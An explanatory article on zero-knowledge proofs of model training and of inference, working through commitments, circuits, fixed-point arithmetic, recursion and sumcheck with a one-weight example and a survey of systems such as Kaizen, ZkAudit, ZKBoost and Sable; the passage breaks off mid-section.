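# Zero-knowledge proofs of training and of inference: what each proves and what is missing without the other

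## Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs applied to neural networks

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information that makes it true. Researchers have applied it to machine learning since at least 2017, where the private information is usually a company's model or the data behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts this work into verifiable training, testing and inference. A proof of training concerns how a provider made a model, while a proof of inference concerns which model computed a particular answer.

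Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a neural network. It keeps the network secret because competitors could copy it, and the training data secret because they consist of other people's credit histories. A customer who is turned down may want to know how the lender made this model, and whether this model decided the case. The lender could fully answer either question without answering the other. The second question is a practical one. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that people who reach a model only through a remote interface cannot tell which version they are getting, and that the operator may be running a cheaper one than they paid for.

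### Training and inference

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, a program starts from arbitrary weights, computes predictions for a few examples and measures how wrong they are with a loss function. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. This rate of change is the gradient. Each weight moves a small step against its gradient:

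new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times, often millions, with different examples. The final weights therefore depend on the data and also on the starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the examples.

Inference passes the input through the network's layers once to produce an output, without changing the weights. A language model performs this forward computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Training is a far longer computation than inference, but both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so the same cryptography can handle either.

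### Statement, witness and what a proof guarantees

The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the set of private values that make it true. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two through a relation, a fixed rule that takes a statement and a witness and returns yes or no. The prover shows that it holds a witness for which the rule returns yes. For the lender, the statement might be that the network behind a published value gives this application a score of 640. The witness would contain the weights and every intermediate result of the calculation. The proof does not hide the application or the score, because both are part of the statement.

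Completeness means that an honest provider with a valid witness always convinces an honest verifier. Knowledge soundness protects the verifier against a dishonest provider. If the verifier accepts, the provider actually holds a valid witness, except with negligible probability. This is a stronger guarantee than the statement merely being true. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 bits. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so some two inputs must share an output, and anyone can prove that such a pair exists without knowing a particular one.

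How small "negligible" is depends on the system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models with an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, where an attempt is one evaluation of a hash function. A dishonest provider can keep trying in private, which raises its chance of success, but after 2⁶⁰ attempts that chance would still be only about 2⁻⁴³. Bounds of this kind assume that the provider has limited computing power. Strictly, cryptographers call a system with such a bound an argument and reserve "proof" for guarantees that hold against unlimited computing power, but Balan and colleagues use "proof" for both, as is now common.

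In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing from the exchange with the prover except that a witness exists. A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge, as Sable's proofs are. Each one opens an encoded copy of the weights at 153 random places. A single proof reveals very little, but Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 of them a client could recover every weight by linear algebra, and therefore intends the system for models whose weights are already public. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency world often write "ZK" for proofs that are merely short, so a product's name is not a reliable sign that its proofs are zero-knowledge.

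Succinctness, a separate property, means that the proof is small and that checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. One example is FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves answers from a model with 400 billion weights. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds without a GPU. The provider needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. Anthropic's team also proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the FlashProve protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. These proofs cover the protocol, and the team does not promise that the program running on the GPU matches it in every detail.

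### Commitments

A customer who asks about "this model" needs something for the phrase to refer to, although nobody outside the company may see the weights. A commitment fills that gap. The provider feeds the weights m and a random number ρ into a public algorithm and publishes the result:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

Luck and colleagues require the commitment to be hiding, meaning that com leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning that the provider cannot feasibly open the same com to two different values of m. A provider can commit to its training data in the same way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a procedure in which the provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

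Mixing a long random number ρ into the hash prevents anyone from guessing the secret. Without it, if the secret were a single small number, anyone could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until a result matched the hash the provider published. For open weights, which don't need hiding, Solberg uses a plain hash-based commitment that anyone can recompute from the published file.

Commitments also show why proofs should have knowledge soundness. A commitment is far shorter than the weights it represents. FlashProve's takes up 6.5 MB, while 400 billion four-bit weights take up about 200 GB. Many different sets of weights must therefore share any given commitment, just as many inputs share a SHA-256 output. Weights that match the commitment and produce a score of 640 would exist almost regardless of what the lender did, so a useful proof must show that the lender knows such weights. Binding then ensures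 that the lender knows only one such set and uses that set every time.

A commitment alone doesn't show where its contents came from or whether they are any good. The lender could commit to random numbers, and no one could tell from the published value.

### From a network to equations over a finite field

Before a proof system can be applied to a program, an engineer or a compiler must rewrite the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of addition and multiplication gates connected by wires that carry values from a finite field. The simplest finite field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p like the hours on a clock. Each gate gives an equation, such as a·b − c = 0 for a gate that multiplies a by b to get c. The provider runs the model, records the value on every wire and adds this record to the witness. The provider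 then proves the claim about the network by proving that a very long list of equations all hold.

Checking the equations one by one would take as long as running the network and would expose the values. Instead, the proof system combines them into one polynomial, which is zero everywhere if every equation holds, and tests it at a random point. In the form that Solberg uses, if even one of 2ⁿ equations fails, the probability that the polynomial is still zero at a random point is at most n divided by the size of the field. For a trillion equations, n is about 40, and Sable draws its random points from a field of roughly 2¹²⁴ elements, so the test misses a false equation with probability below 2⁻¹¹⁸. The provider has to commit to the wire values before it learns the random point, because otherwise it could choose values that make the polynomial zero there.

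Some steps in a network, such as division and the exponential function, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the designers publish a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the witness is a list of values, the statement is a commitment to that list together with the table, and the claim is that every value on the list appears in the table. If the table contains all the numbers in an interval, the same method gives a range proof, which shows that a value lies within that interval.

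The circuit is usually public. In the scheme that Peng and colleagues describe, a setup algorithm takes the circuit and produces the public keys for proving and verifying. The verifier has to know which computation the keys represent for the proof to mean anything. Anyone who reads the circuit can see how many layers the network has, how wide they are and which functions they apply. Only the numbers inside stay secret. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve likewise hides the weights and leaves the architecture visible.

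### Fixed-point arithmetic

GPUs compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation, and round after every operation. Finite fields contain no such numbers, and imitating them takes a lot of computation, which could make proving more than 1,200 times slower according to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026). Solberg stresses that rounding also makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions, which shifts with the software and with the number of requests a server handles at once. The same weights and input can then give slightly different results, which leaves no single correct output to prove.

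Most systems therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents real numbers as scaled integers. The designer picks a scale S = 2ᵇ, multiplies every real number by S and rounds. The product of two such integers is scaled by S², so the circuit divides by S after each multiplication, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes. The largest field elements represent negative numbers, with p − 1 standing for −1.

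*Bionetta* (2025) includes an exercise in multiplying 0.2 by −0.3 in the field of 9,967 elements with b = 5, which gives a scale of 2⁵ = 32. Scaling turns 0.2 into 6.4, which rounds to 6, and −0.3 into −9.6, which rounds to −10 and is represented in the field as 9,957. The product of 6 and 9,957 wraps to 9,907, which represents −60. Dividing −60 by 32 twice gives about −0.0586, while the exact answer is −0.06. More bits make the error smaller. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 15 fractional bits for some of its values, so it represents those values in steps of about 0.00003.

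A dishonest provider could also use wrapping to alter the computation and still pass verification. In the field of 9,967 elements, 100 times 100 wraps to 33, so the equation for that gate would accept 33 as the product. Large networks come close to the limit even in normal operation. Solberg notes that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers reaches 2²⁹, and Sable's prime is only about 2³¹. Range proofs prevent this kind of cheating by showing that the values stay too small to wrap.

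The provider therefore proves a statement about an integer model, which differs somewhat from the model the developer trained. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, to integers and found that its first choice of next token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions. That figure probably overstates the loss in quality, since two tokens often serve equally well, and Solberg's integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the integer version, and a proof about that version does not cover the original.

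### A model with one weight

A network with a single weight, w, is enough to follow the rest of the argument. For an input x, it predicts w times x. Its training data are two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input followed by its correct output. A weight of 2 fits them exactly. The provider keeps the weight and the data secret but publishes a commitment to the weight, C_w, and another to the data, C_D. Everybody knows the architecture, which is one multiplication.

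A user who sends in 3 and gets back 6 can divide to find w, which is the whole model. Zero knowledge doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what the proof reveals. The example is unrealistically small in this respect, since one answer from a model with billions of weights reveals very little about them.

The provider deals with two kinds of verifier. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurance company has a secret model for deciding claims. An auditor examines the model before the company uses it, and customers later send it their cases. The lender is in the same position.

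| Party | Holds | Wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (the lender) | The weight w, the training data, the random numbers behind C_w and C_D, and the inputs that users send | Nothing from the proofs; wants others to accept them without seeing the weight or the data |
| User (the customer) | Their own input x, the answer, C_w and any proof that comes with the answer | Whether the model behind C_w computed this answer |
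| Auditor | C_w, C_D, the stated training procedure and any proof about training | How the provider made the model behind C_w, and whether users get that model |

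## What a proof of training states

The auditor in this example holds a commitment to the data and a commitment to the weight, and wants evidence that the provider's stated procedure turned the one into the other. A proof system can check this only as a relation between a statement and a witness. Let D be the training data, M the finished model, T the training procedure and r the random numbers that the procedure uses. The statement consists of two commitments, C_D and C_M, and a description of T. The witness consists of D, M, r and the random numbers ρ_D and ρ_M that went into the commitments. The relation returns yes if all three of these equations hold:

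C_D = Commit(D; ρ_D)

C_M = Commit(M; ρ_M)

M = T(D, r)

The first two equations tie the public commitments to hidden values, and the third is the claim about origin. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), which defined proofs of training, includes the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each step) in the public description of T. A verifier who didn't know these wouldn't know what kind of training the provider had proved.

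Garg and colleagues assume an honest commitment to D and r, and require that no provider with limited computing power can get a verifier to accept any model other than T(D, r). *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on tree models, instead requires knowledge soundness, which means that a provider whose proof passes must know a dataset D and a model M that fit the two commitments and the procedure. The second definition fits the lender's case better, because the lender itself commits to the data and the auditor has no reason to assume that it did so honestly.

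The third equation is well defined only if T gives exactly one result for each D and r. Floating-point training fails this condition for the same reason floating-point inference does, and small differences carry forward because each step starts from the result of the last. Proofs of training are therefore about a fixed-point version of the procedure.

### Two training steps as equations

Suppose the provider of the one-weight model publishes this procedure. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The program takes one step on the first example, (1, 2), and one on the second, (2, 4). The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², so the gradient with respect to w is (wx − y)·x.

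| Quantity | Equation | Step 1: x = 1, y = 2 | Step 2: x = 2, y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p = w·x | 0 | 0.4 |
| Error | e = p − y | −2 | −3.6 |
| Gradient | g = e·x | −2 | −7.2 |
| New weight | w′ = w − 0.1·g | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The proof checks these eight equations, four for each step, and several more that hold the run together:

- The weight at the beginning of step 1 is 0.
- The weight at the beginning of step 2 equals the new weight from step 1.
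- The values of x and y are the ones inside C_D, in the stated order.
- The last new weight is the value inside C_w.

Each of the connecting equations is necessary. Without the second, for example, the provider could run step 2 from any weight. The auditor sees only the two commitments, the procedure and the proof, and none of the numbers in the table.

The final weight of 0.92 is still far from 2, the weight that fits both examples. The relation still holds, because it requires only that the provider followed the procedure, whether or not the resulting model is good. Each further pass over the two examples multiplies the remaining distance by 0.54, so after ten passes in total the weight would be about 0.004 away from 2.

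Fixed-point arithmetic changes these numbers. With a scale of 32, the learning rate becomes 3.2, which rounds to 3. The first step then gives a weight of 6, which represents 0.1875. In the second step the program has to divide 696 by 32, which is 21.75, and if it rounds this to 22, the run ends at 28, which represents 0.875. If it drops the fraction instead, the run ends at about 0.84. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show how to enforce rounding to the nearest integer inside a circuit. To divide a by c, the provider supplies a quotient b and a remainder s that satisfy

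2a + c = 2c·b + s, with 0 ≤ s < 2c

For 696 and 32, only b = 22 and s = 16 fit. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues replaced this rounding with plain integer division in three small image networks, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. Training is more sensitive to precision than inference because its updates are small. With a scale of 32, any update below 1/64 rounds to zero and leaves the weight unchanged.

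The proof for a real network has the same structure but far more equations. For every training step, the provider proves that it correctly computed the predictions (the forward pass), the gradients (the backward pass) and the weight update. The backward pass needs little new cryptography because it often has the same form as the forward pass. For example, the backward pass of a convolution, the basic operation of image networks, is another convolution.

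### Who chooses the starting point and the random numbers

If the provider could choose the starting weight freely, the proof would give no information about how the data influenced the final weight. With a starting weight of w₀ instead of 0, the two steps end at 0.54·w₀ + 0.92. A provider that wants a final weight of 5 can solve for w₀, start at about 7.56 and run both steps correctly. It can reach any other final weight in the same way. The starting weights therefore have to be public constants, a model that everyone can inspect, or the output of a random source that the provider doesn't control.

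The order of the examples needs the same treatment. It makes no difference in the worked example, because a weight of 2 fits both examples exactly. If the second example were (2, 5), the final weight would be 1.12 in one order and 1.10 in the other. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that, in a large network, a provider could use the order to change the model's behaviour on specific inputs without anyone noticing.

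Even if the starting weights and the order are random, a provider can redraw them until it likes the result. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues measured how many predictions this can change. On each of five datasets, they trained a reference model by logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no predictions. They then trained 1,000 more models that differed only in the seed, the number from which a program derives all its random choices. They counted the reference model's prediction for a test case as confident if its probability was below 45% or above 55%. Depending on the dataset, a suitable choice of seed could reverse between 1.5% and 13.5% of these confident predictions. The lender could therefore train 1,000 models, keep one that turns down a particular applicant and give a valid proof of its training.

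Garg and colleagues let the verifier supply r, which stops this attack when there is a single auditor. Tan and colleagues object that with many verifiers, the provider would have to train a new model for each one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a public source of timestamped random bits. The provider publishes a commitment to every training example, in a sorted list so that the provider cannot choose the list's order, and then derives the training order from the random bits. If no such source is available, the provider can hash the list of commitments and use the result as r.

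Tan and colleagues describe a weakness in this fallback. A hiding commitment contains random numbers that the provider chooses, so the provider can redo the commitments until their hash gives a convenient r. Hashing the data directly would remove that freedom, but the provider would then have to prove in zero knowledge that it computed the hash correctly, which takes considerably more computation. A similar problem arises wherever the provider may choose part of T after seeing results. For example, a lender that tries twenty learning rates and publishes the one it prefers can prove that run as easily as any other.

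### Proving a long run step by step

The usual approach is to prove each training step separately and then connect the proofs. A provider could in principle write the whole run as one circuit, but Garg and colleagues explain that this fails in practice because most systems with short proofs need the complete record of the computation in memory. One earlier attempt, with a linear model, ran out of memory at only 2,000 data points.

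*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes such a chain. Let h₀ be a hash of the starting weights and h_t the hash of the state after t steps. The proof for one step shows that the procedure, applied to the weights represented by h_t, gives the weights represented by h_{t+1}. Each new hash also covers the learning rate, the step number and an identifier for the batch, which ties every step to its place in the schedule. Many training programs store running averages of past gradients and use them in the next update, so the chain has to include these averages as well as the weights.

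A verifier could check the step proofs one at a time. In ZkAudit, the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, each check takes about 10 milliseconds, so a million would take nearly three hours. The chance of a successful forgery also grows with the number of steps. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that a run of millions of steps reduces security by about 25 bits, from the 128 bits of a single proof to roughly 100.

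Recursion replaces all these proofs with a single one. Checking a proof is a computation, so an engineer can write the checking program as a circuit, and the provider can prove that this program accepted the proof. In the worked example, one proof covers the step from 0 to 0.2 and another covers the step from 0.2 to 0.92. The provider then proves that it holds two valid proofs and that the first ends at the hash where the second begins. The new proof covers both steps, from 0 to 0.92, and its statement omits the middle hash. For 1,024 steps, the provider merges 512 pairs, then 256 pairs of the results, and so on. After ten rounds and 1,023 mergers, one proof remains, and its statement contains only the first and last hashes.

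The verifier's work no longer grows with the length of the run, but the provider's still does, because the provider has to prove every step and also perform the mergers.

### From logistic regression to neural networks

Work on verifiable training predates the definition. Peng and colleagues begin their account with VeriML, from 2021, and also describe Hydra, which adapted a method for proving inference to the training of neural networks. Hydra rounds the weights during training, starting with the bottom layers. It freezes the rounded weights, retrains the rest, and then moves up to the next part of the network.

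Garg and colleagues' system for logistic regression combines two kinds of proof. In the first, the provider simulates several parties carrying out the computation together, and the verifier inspects the records of a few parties chosen at random. The provider can produce this proof quickly, but its size grows with the size of the computation. The second kind of proof is very short but takes very long to produce. The system uses the first kind for operations such as rounding, which are awkward in a finite field, and techniques from the second for additions and multiplications. On 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, training took about one second in ordinary arithmetic. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data that the provider can reuse when it trains another model on the same records.

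In deep networks, the proof must also handle the activation functions between layers. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through where the number was positive and stops where it was negative. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the number's sign determines what ReLU does in both passes. The provider commits to the sign and absolute value of every such number, and a single equation with a random coefficient checks both passes.

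These commitments also split the computation into pieces that the provider can prove in any order, although training itself had to run in sequence. The provider stacks matching pieces from different layers and steps into one large array and proves them together on a GPU, which takes less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights. But the commitments still grow roughly with the square root of the run's length.

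*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which uses recursion to avoid this growth. After each step, the provider holds a commitment to the current weights and a short proof of all the training so far. The provider can stop after any step and doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. Proving one step takes about 15 minutes for VGG-11, an image network, with 16 images in a batch. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that this is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursion.

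Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither zkDL nor Kaizen includes softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If numbers are multiplied by 1,000 and stored as integers, exponentials equal to 0.5 and 1 become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each integer by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which represent probabilities of 0 and 0.001 instead of one third and two thirds. ZkAudit multiplies the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues removed their version of softmax, training failed altogether.

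ZkAudit's proving time depends mainly on numerical precision. Proving one training step of the MobileNet v2 network on a single image takes 47.5 seconds at a scale of 2¹² and 328.3 seconds at 2¹⁵. Each additional bit nearly doubles the time because it doubles the size of the lookup tables. At a scale of 2¹⁵, accuracy on three image datasets was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary floating-point training.

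The paper's two best-known prices are for audits, which form the second half of ZkAudit and take place after training. An auditor names a function, and the provider proves its result on the committed data and weights. Checking whether a film recommender ranked an item suspiciously low cost $10.59, and comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. The proof of training itself starts at $282 if the provider accepts a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. That buys about 219 hours of computing at the price Waiwitlikhit and colleagues paid for a cloud machine. They trained the models in full but estimated the cost of proving the complete runs. One audit, which compares two separately trained models, came to $8,456, mostly because both training runs need proofs.

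*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and reuse the same weights at every position. The system includes softmax. The figures below come from different networks, batch sizes and machines, so they allow only a rough comparison of speed.

| System | What it trains | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
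| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 262,144 records | 518 s for the run, 3,690 s for data checks | Under 350 MB | About 27 s |
| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 s per step of 64 images | Grows slowly with the run | Grows slowly with the run |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 15 min per step of 16 images | 1.63 MB for any number of steps | 130 ms |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 47.5 to 328.3 s per image | 9 kB per proof | About 10 ms per proof |
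| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 s per step | 165 kB for any number of steps | 20 ms |

The largest of these networks has 12 million weights, while current language models have billions. As of October 2026, proving the full training process for such models still takes too much computation to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers therefore propose proving only a sample of the training steps.

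### Checking finished trees

The relation requires M to equal T(D, r), but the circuit doesn't have to run T to prove this. ZKBoost uses this fact to prove training for XGBoost, a program that banks often use for tables of data such as credit histories. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree sends an example left or right at a series of thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number.

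Repeating this growth inside a proof would be slow. At every node the program compares many possible thresholds and divides the examples between two branches, and the proof has to hide which example went where. The trees must also be grown in order, because each depends on the predictions of the earlier ones. Melissaris and colleagues instead start from the finished trees, which the provider already has. The provider runs every example through every tree to get all the intermediate predictions. The circuit can then check the trees in parallel, confirming that every threshold is the best one available at its node and that every leaf holds the right number. Melissaris and colleagues prove that this check accepts exactly those trees that XGBoost would have grown from the same data, so the provider proves the original relation with less computation.

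ZKBoost's fixed-point version of XGBoost stays within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy on three datasets, including one on credit defaults. For random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, ZKBoost is three to six times faster than the closest earlier system, Sparrow. It also adds range proofs that some earlier proofs of training lacked, so a provider can't use arithmetic wraparound to pass off trees that the training program would never have produced. It fills pruned branches with dummy nodes to hide the tree's shape, which would reveal something about the data.

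### Proving that the model is near the optimum

Tan and colleagues change the relation being proved. They argue that an auditor should care less about the training run than about whether the model is close to the best one for the data, and for some problems the provider can prove this directly.

In the worked example, the losses on the two examples add up to 2.5(w − 2)², and the gradient of this sum is 5(w − 2). The gradient's magnitude is therefore five times the distance between the weight and its best value. If the provider proves that this magnitude is at most 0.02 at the committed weight, the auditor knows that the weight is within 0.004 of the optimum. The proof covers one gradient computation over the data, however many steps the provider trained for.

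The general version needs a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and curves upwards at no less than some rate m everywhere. Such a loss has exactly one lowest point, w\*, and every weight vector w satisfies

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖gradient at w‖ / m

The value of m is usually unknown, but developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. With this penalty, a convex loss has an m of at least λ, so the provider can divide by λ instead and still get a valid bound. The circuit computes a lower and an upper limit for every value and uses the upper limit at the end, so that rounding never makes the bound too small.

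Tan and colleagues proved distances below 0.01 for logistic regression on all five datasets. The proofs took between 13 minutes and about five hours. Compared with a proof of 1,000 passes over the data, their circuit needed about 246 times fewer logic gates of the most resource-intensive type, or around four times fewer multiplications in a finite field. The advantage grows with the number of passes.

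The method also limits the harm a provider can do by picking among many seeds. When Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 models within a distance of 0.01 from the optimum, none reversed a confident prediction, but 10% to 16% of predictions between 45% and 55% could still change. A lender with a 50% cutoff would therefore have some room to manipulate borderline decisions.

Most neural networks don't qualify because their loss has many low points and flat regions, and a small gradient doesn't show which of these the weights have reached. Tan and colleagues list some networks that mathematicians have rewritten as convex problems, including certain two-layer networks, but they tested only logistic regression and support vector machines, both classical methods for sorting cases into two groups. They accept that their technique can't replace Kaizen for the networks that Kaizen handles.

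This kind of proof does not show how the model was produced. The provider may have used a different algorithm from the one it described, or started from a model trained on other people's data and continued training until that data's influence faded. In the worked example, it could have skipped training and divided 4 by 2. This doesn't matter to an auditor who wants a model that fits the committed data, but the proof gives no information about how much computing power the provider used or which procedure it followed.

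zkLLMPoT drops the training data as well, despite having "proof of training" in its name. The provider commits to a language model, and only then does the auditor choose some text, so the provider can't adjust the model to it. The provider proves the model's loss on that text. For the parts of the computation that Liang and colleagues measured, this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The result is a claim about behaviour. Liang and colleagues themselves contrast it with the definition by Garg and colleagues, in which a stated algorithm must have produced the model from committed data.

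### What the relation contains

The relation M = T(D, r) covers the data, the random numbers, the procedure and the finished model. It doesn't constrain the quality of the data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name poisoned training data as an attack that ZkAudit doesn't prevent. The relation also doesn't include a user's input, an answer to a user or a server. In the worked example, the only inputs are 1 and 2, from the training data, and the only predictions are 0 and 0.4, which the training program computed before reaching its final weight.

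## What a proof of inference states

A customer whom the lender turned down holds the two things that the training relation leaves out, an application and a score. To show that the committed model produced that score, the provider proves a different relation. The statement consists of the commitment C_M, the architecture f, the input x and the output y. The witness consists of the weights M and the random number ρ_M that went into the commitment. The relation returns yes if both of these equations hold:

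C_M = Commit(M; ρ_M)

y = f(M, x)

By knowledge soundness, a provider whose proof passes must know weights that open the commitment C_M and produce the output y on the input x. The statement being proved doesn't include the training data D, the training procedure T or the random numbers r, so the provider can prove answers from a model of any origin.

In the worked example, training ended at a weight of 0.92. A user sends 3, and the provider returns 2.76 with a proof. If the provider returned 2.7 instead, it would need a weight of 0.9 to satisfy the second equation, but binding prevents it from opening C_w to 0.9. With fixed-point arithmetic at a scale of 32, the same training run ended at 28. The input becomes 96, and 28 × 96 ÷ 32 is 84, which represents 2.625. A provider that serves this integer version must return 2.625, because the proof covers the integer calculation.

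The architecture f must include every constant outside the weights, such as the scales and the lookup tables. Otherwise, a provider could divide by 16 instead of 32 in the last step and get 5.25 from the same committed weight. In Solberg's design, the verifier therefore takes a hash of these constants from a public registry, never from the server.

The statement also contains the output y exactly as the user received it. If an attacker tampered with the model's text on its way to the user, a threat Anthropic mentions, a proof about the original text would fail for the altered text.

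### Replies of more than one token

One forward pass of a language model gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, while sampling draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stop token or a length limit. A relation for a whole reply has to cover all of these steps.

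In Solberg's relation for Sable, the statement contains the commitment, the prompt, the reply, the decoding rule with its length limit and stop tokens, and a nonce, a random number picked by the client. Every token must follow from the model's scores for the text before it, and the reply must end at its first stop token or at the length limit. Without the second requirement, the first half of any valid reply would also be valid, and a provider could save money by cutting answers short. The prompt must also be complete. Many providers put hidden instructions in front of the user's text, so the model computes its answer from a different input than the one the user sent. Sable's verifier must receive those instructions and rejects a proof that involves a hidden prefix.

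Sable makes sampling provable by computing the seed as a hash of the nonce, the commitment, the prompt and the decoding rule. Suppose three tokens have integer weights of 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, and the seed gives the random number 0.62. Multiplying by 10 and dropping the fraction gives 6. The first token covers 0 to 4, the second covers 5 to 7 and the third covers 8 and 9, so the second token is the only correct choice. The provider can't pick the seed, but it could refuse to answer until a new nonce produces a seed it prefers. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send the nonce only after the provider has committed to answering.

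A model writes its reply one token at a time, but the proof doesn't have to follow that order. Once the reply exists, a single forward pass over the prompt and the reply gives the scores at every position. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, the pass covers 1,199 positions, because the last token is never fed back into the model. The proof then checks the choice of token at the last 200 positions. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that a finished sequence is correct. The paper explains that a circuit for the writing process would either grow with the square of the reply's length or need a computationally heavy imitation of computer memory.

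### Matrix products and the sumcheck protocol

Most of a forward pass consists of matrix products. Suppose two tokens enter the last layer of a tiny network, each represented by two numbers. The matrix A contains these numbers, W contains the layer's secret weights, and Y = A·W is the output that the user receives:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A (input to the layer) | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
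| W (weights) | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Y (output) | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The user could check Y by repeating the multiplication, but doesn't have A or W. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, replaces the multiplication with a check at random points. It relies on one operation. A random number r turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into

(1 − r)·a + r·b

This is the height at r of the straight line that passes through a at 0 and b at 1.

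The user picks two random numbers, 2 for rows and 3 for columns. Combining the two rows of Y with r = 2 gives (67, 78), and combining these two entries with r = 3 gives 100. The provider uses the same random numbers to combine the rows of A into (5, 6) and the columns of W into (8, 10). If Y is A·W, then 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must equal 100, so checking this one sum replaces checking all four entries of Y.

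To prove this sum, the provider draws a line through each pair. The line 5 + z passes through 5 and 6, and the line 8 + 2z passes through 8 and 10. The provider multiplies them and sends the user the result:

g(z) = (5 + z)(8 + 2z) = 2z² + 18z + 40

The user checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a third random number, 4, and computes g(4) = 144. At z = 4, the first line has the value 9 and the second has the value 16, and 9 × 16 = 144. This reduces the claim about the whole matrix product to a claim about one value computed from A and one computed from W.

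Suppose the provider changes the 50 in Y to 51. The user's combination becomes 106 instead of 100, so the provider has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 8z² + 18z + 40. At z = 4 this gives 240, while the true lines still give 144, so the provider would have to lie about the 9 or the 16 as well. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so in a field as large as the one Sable draws its random numbers from, a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing the check.

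Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so larger matrices need more rounds. A layer that adds up 5,120 products per output needs 13. The provider's work on the proof grows with the number of entries in A and W, which is far smaller than the number of multiplications in the product. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one matrix product in Qwen2.5-32B takes about 580 billion multiplications, but the two matrices together have only about 160 million entries. Proving the product therefore takes relatively little extra computation once the provider has computed it.

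In practice, the provider derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the user doesn't have to send any. This makes the proof a file that anyone can check later. A Sable proof uses about a million of these numbers.

### From the output back to the input

The user still has to check the 9 and the 16. The 16 depends only on the weights and the random numbers:

6·5 − 9·6 − 8·7 + 12·8 = 16

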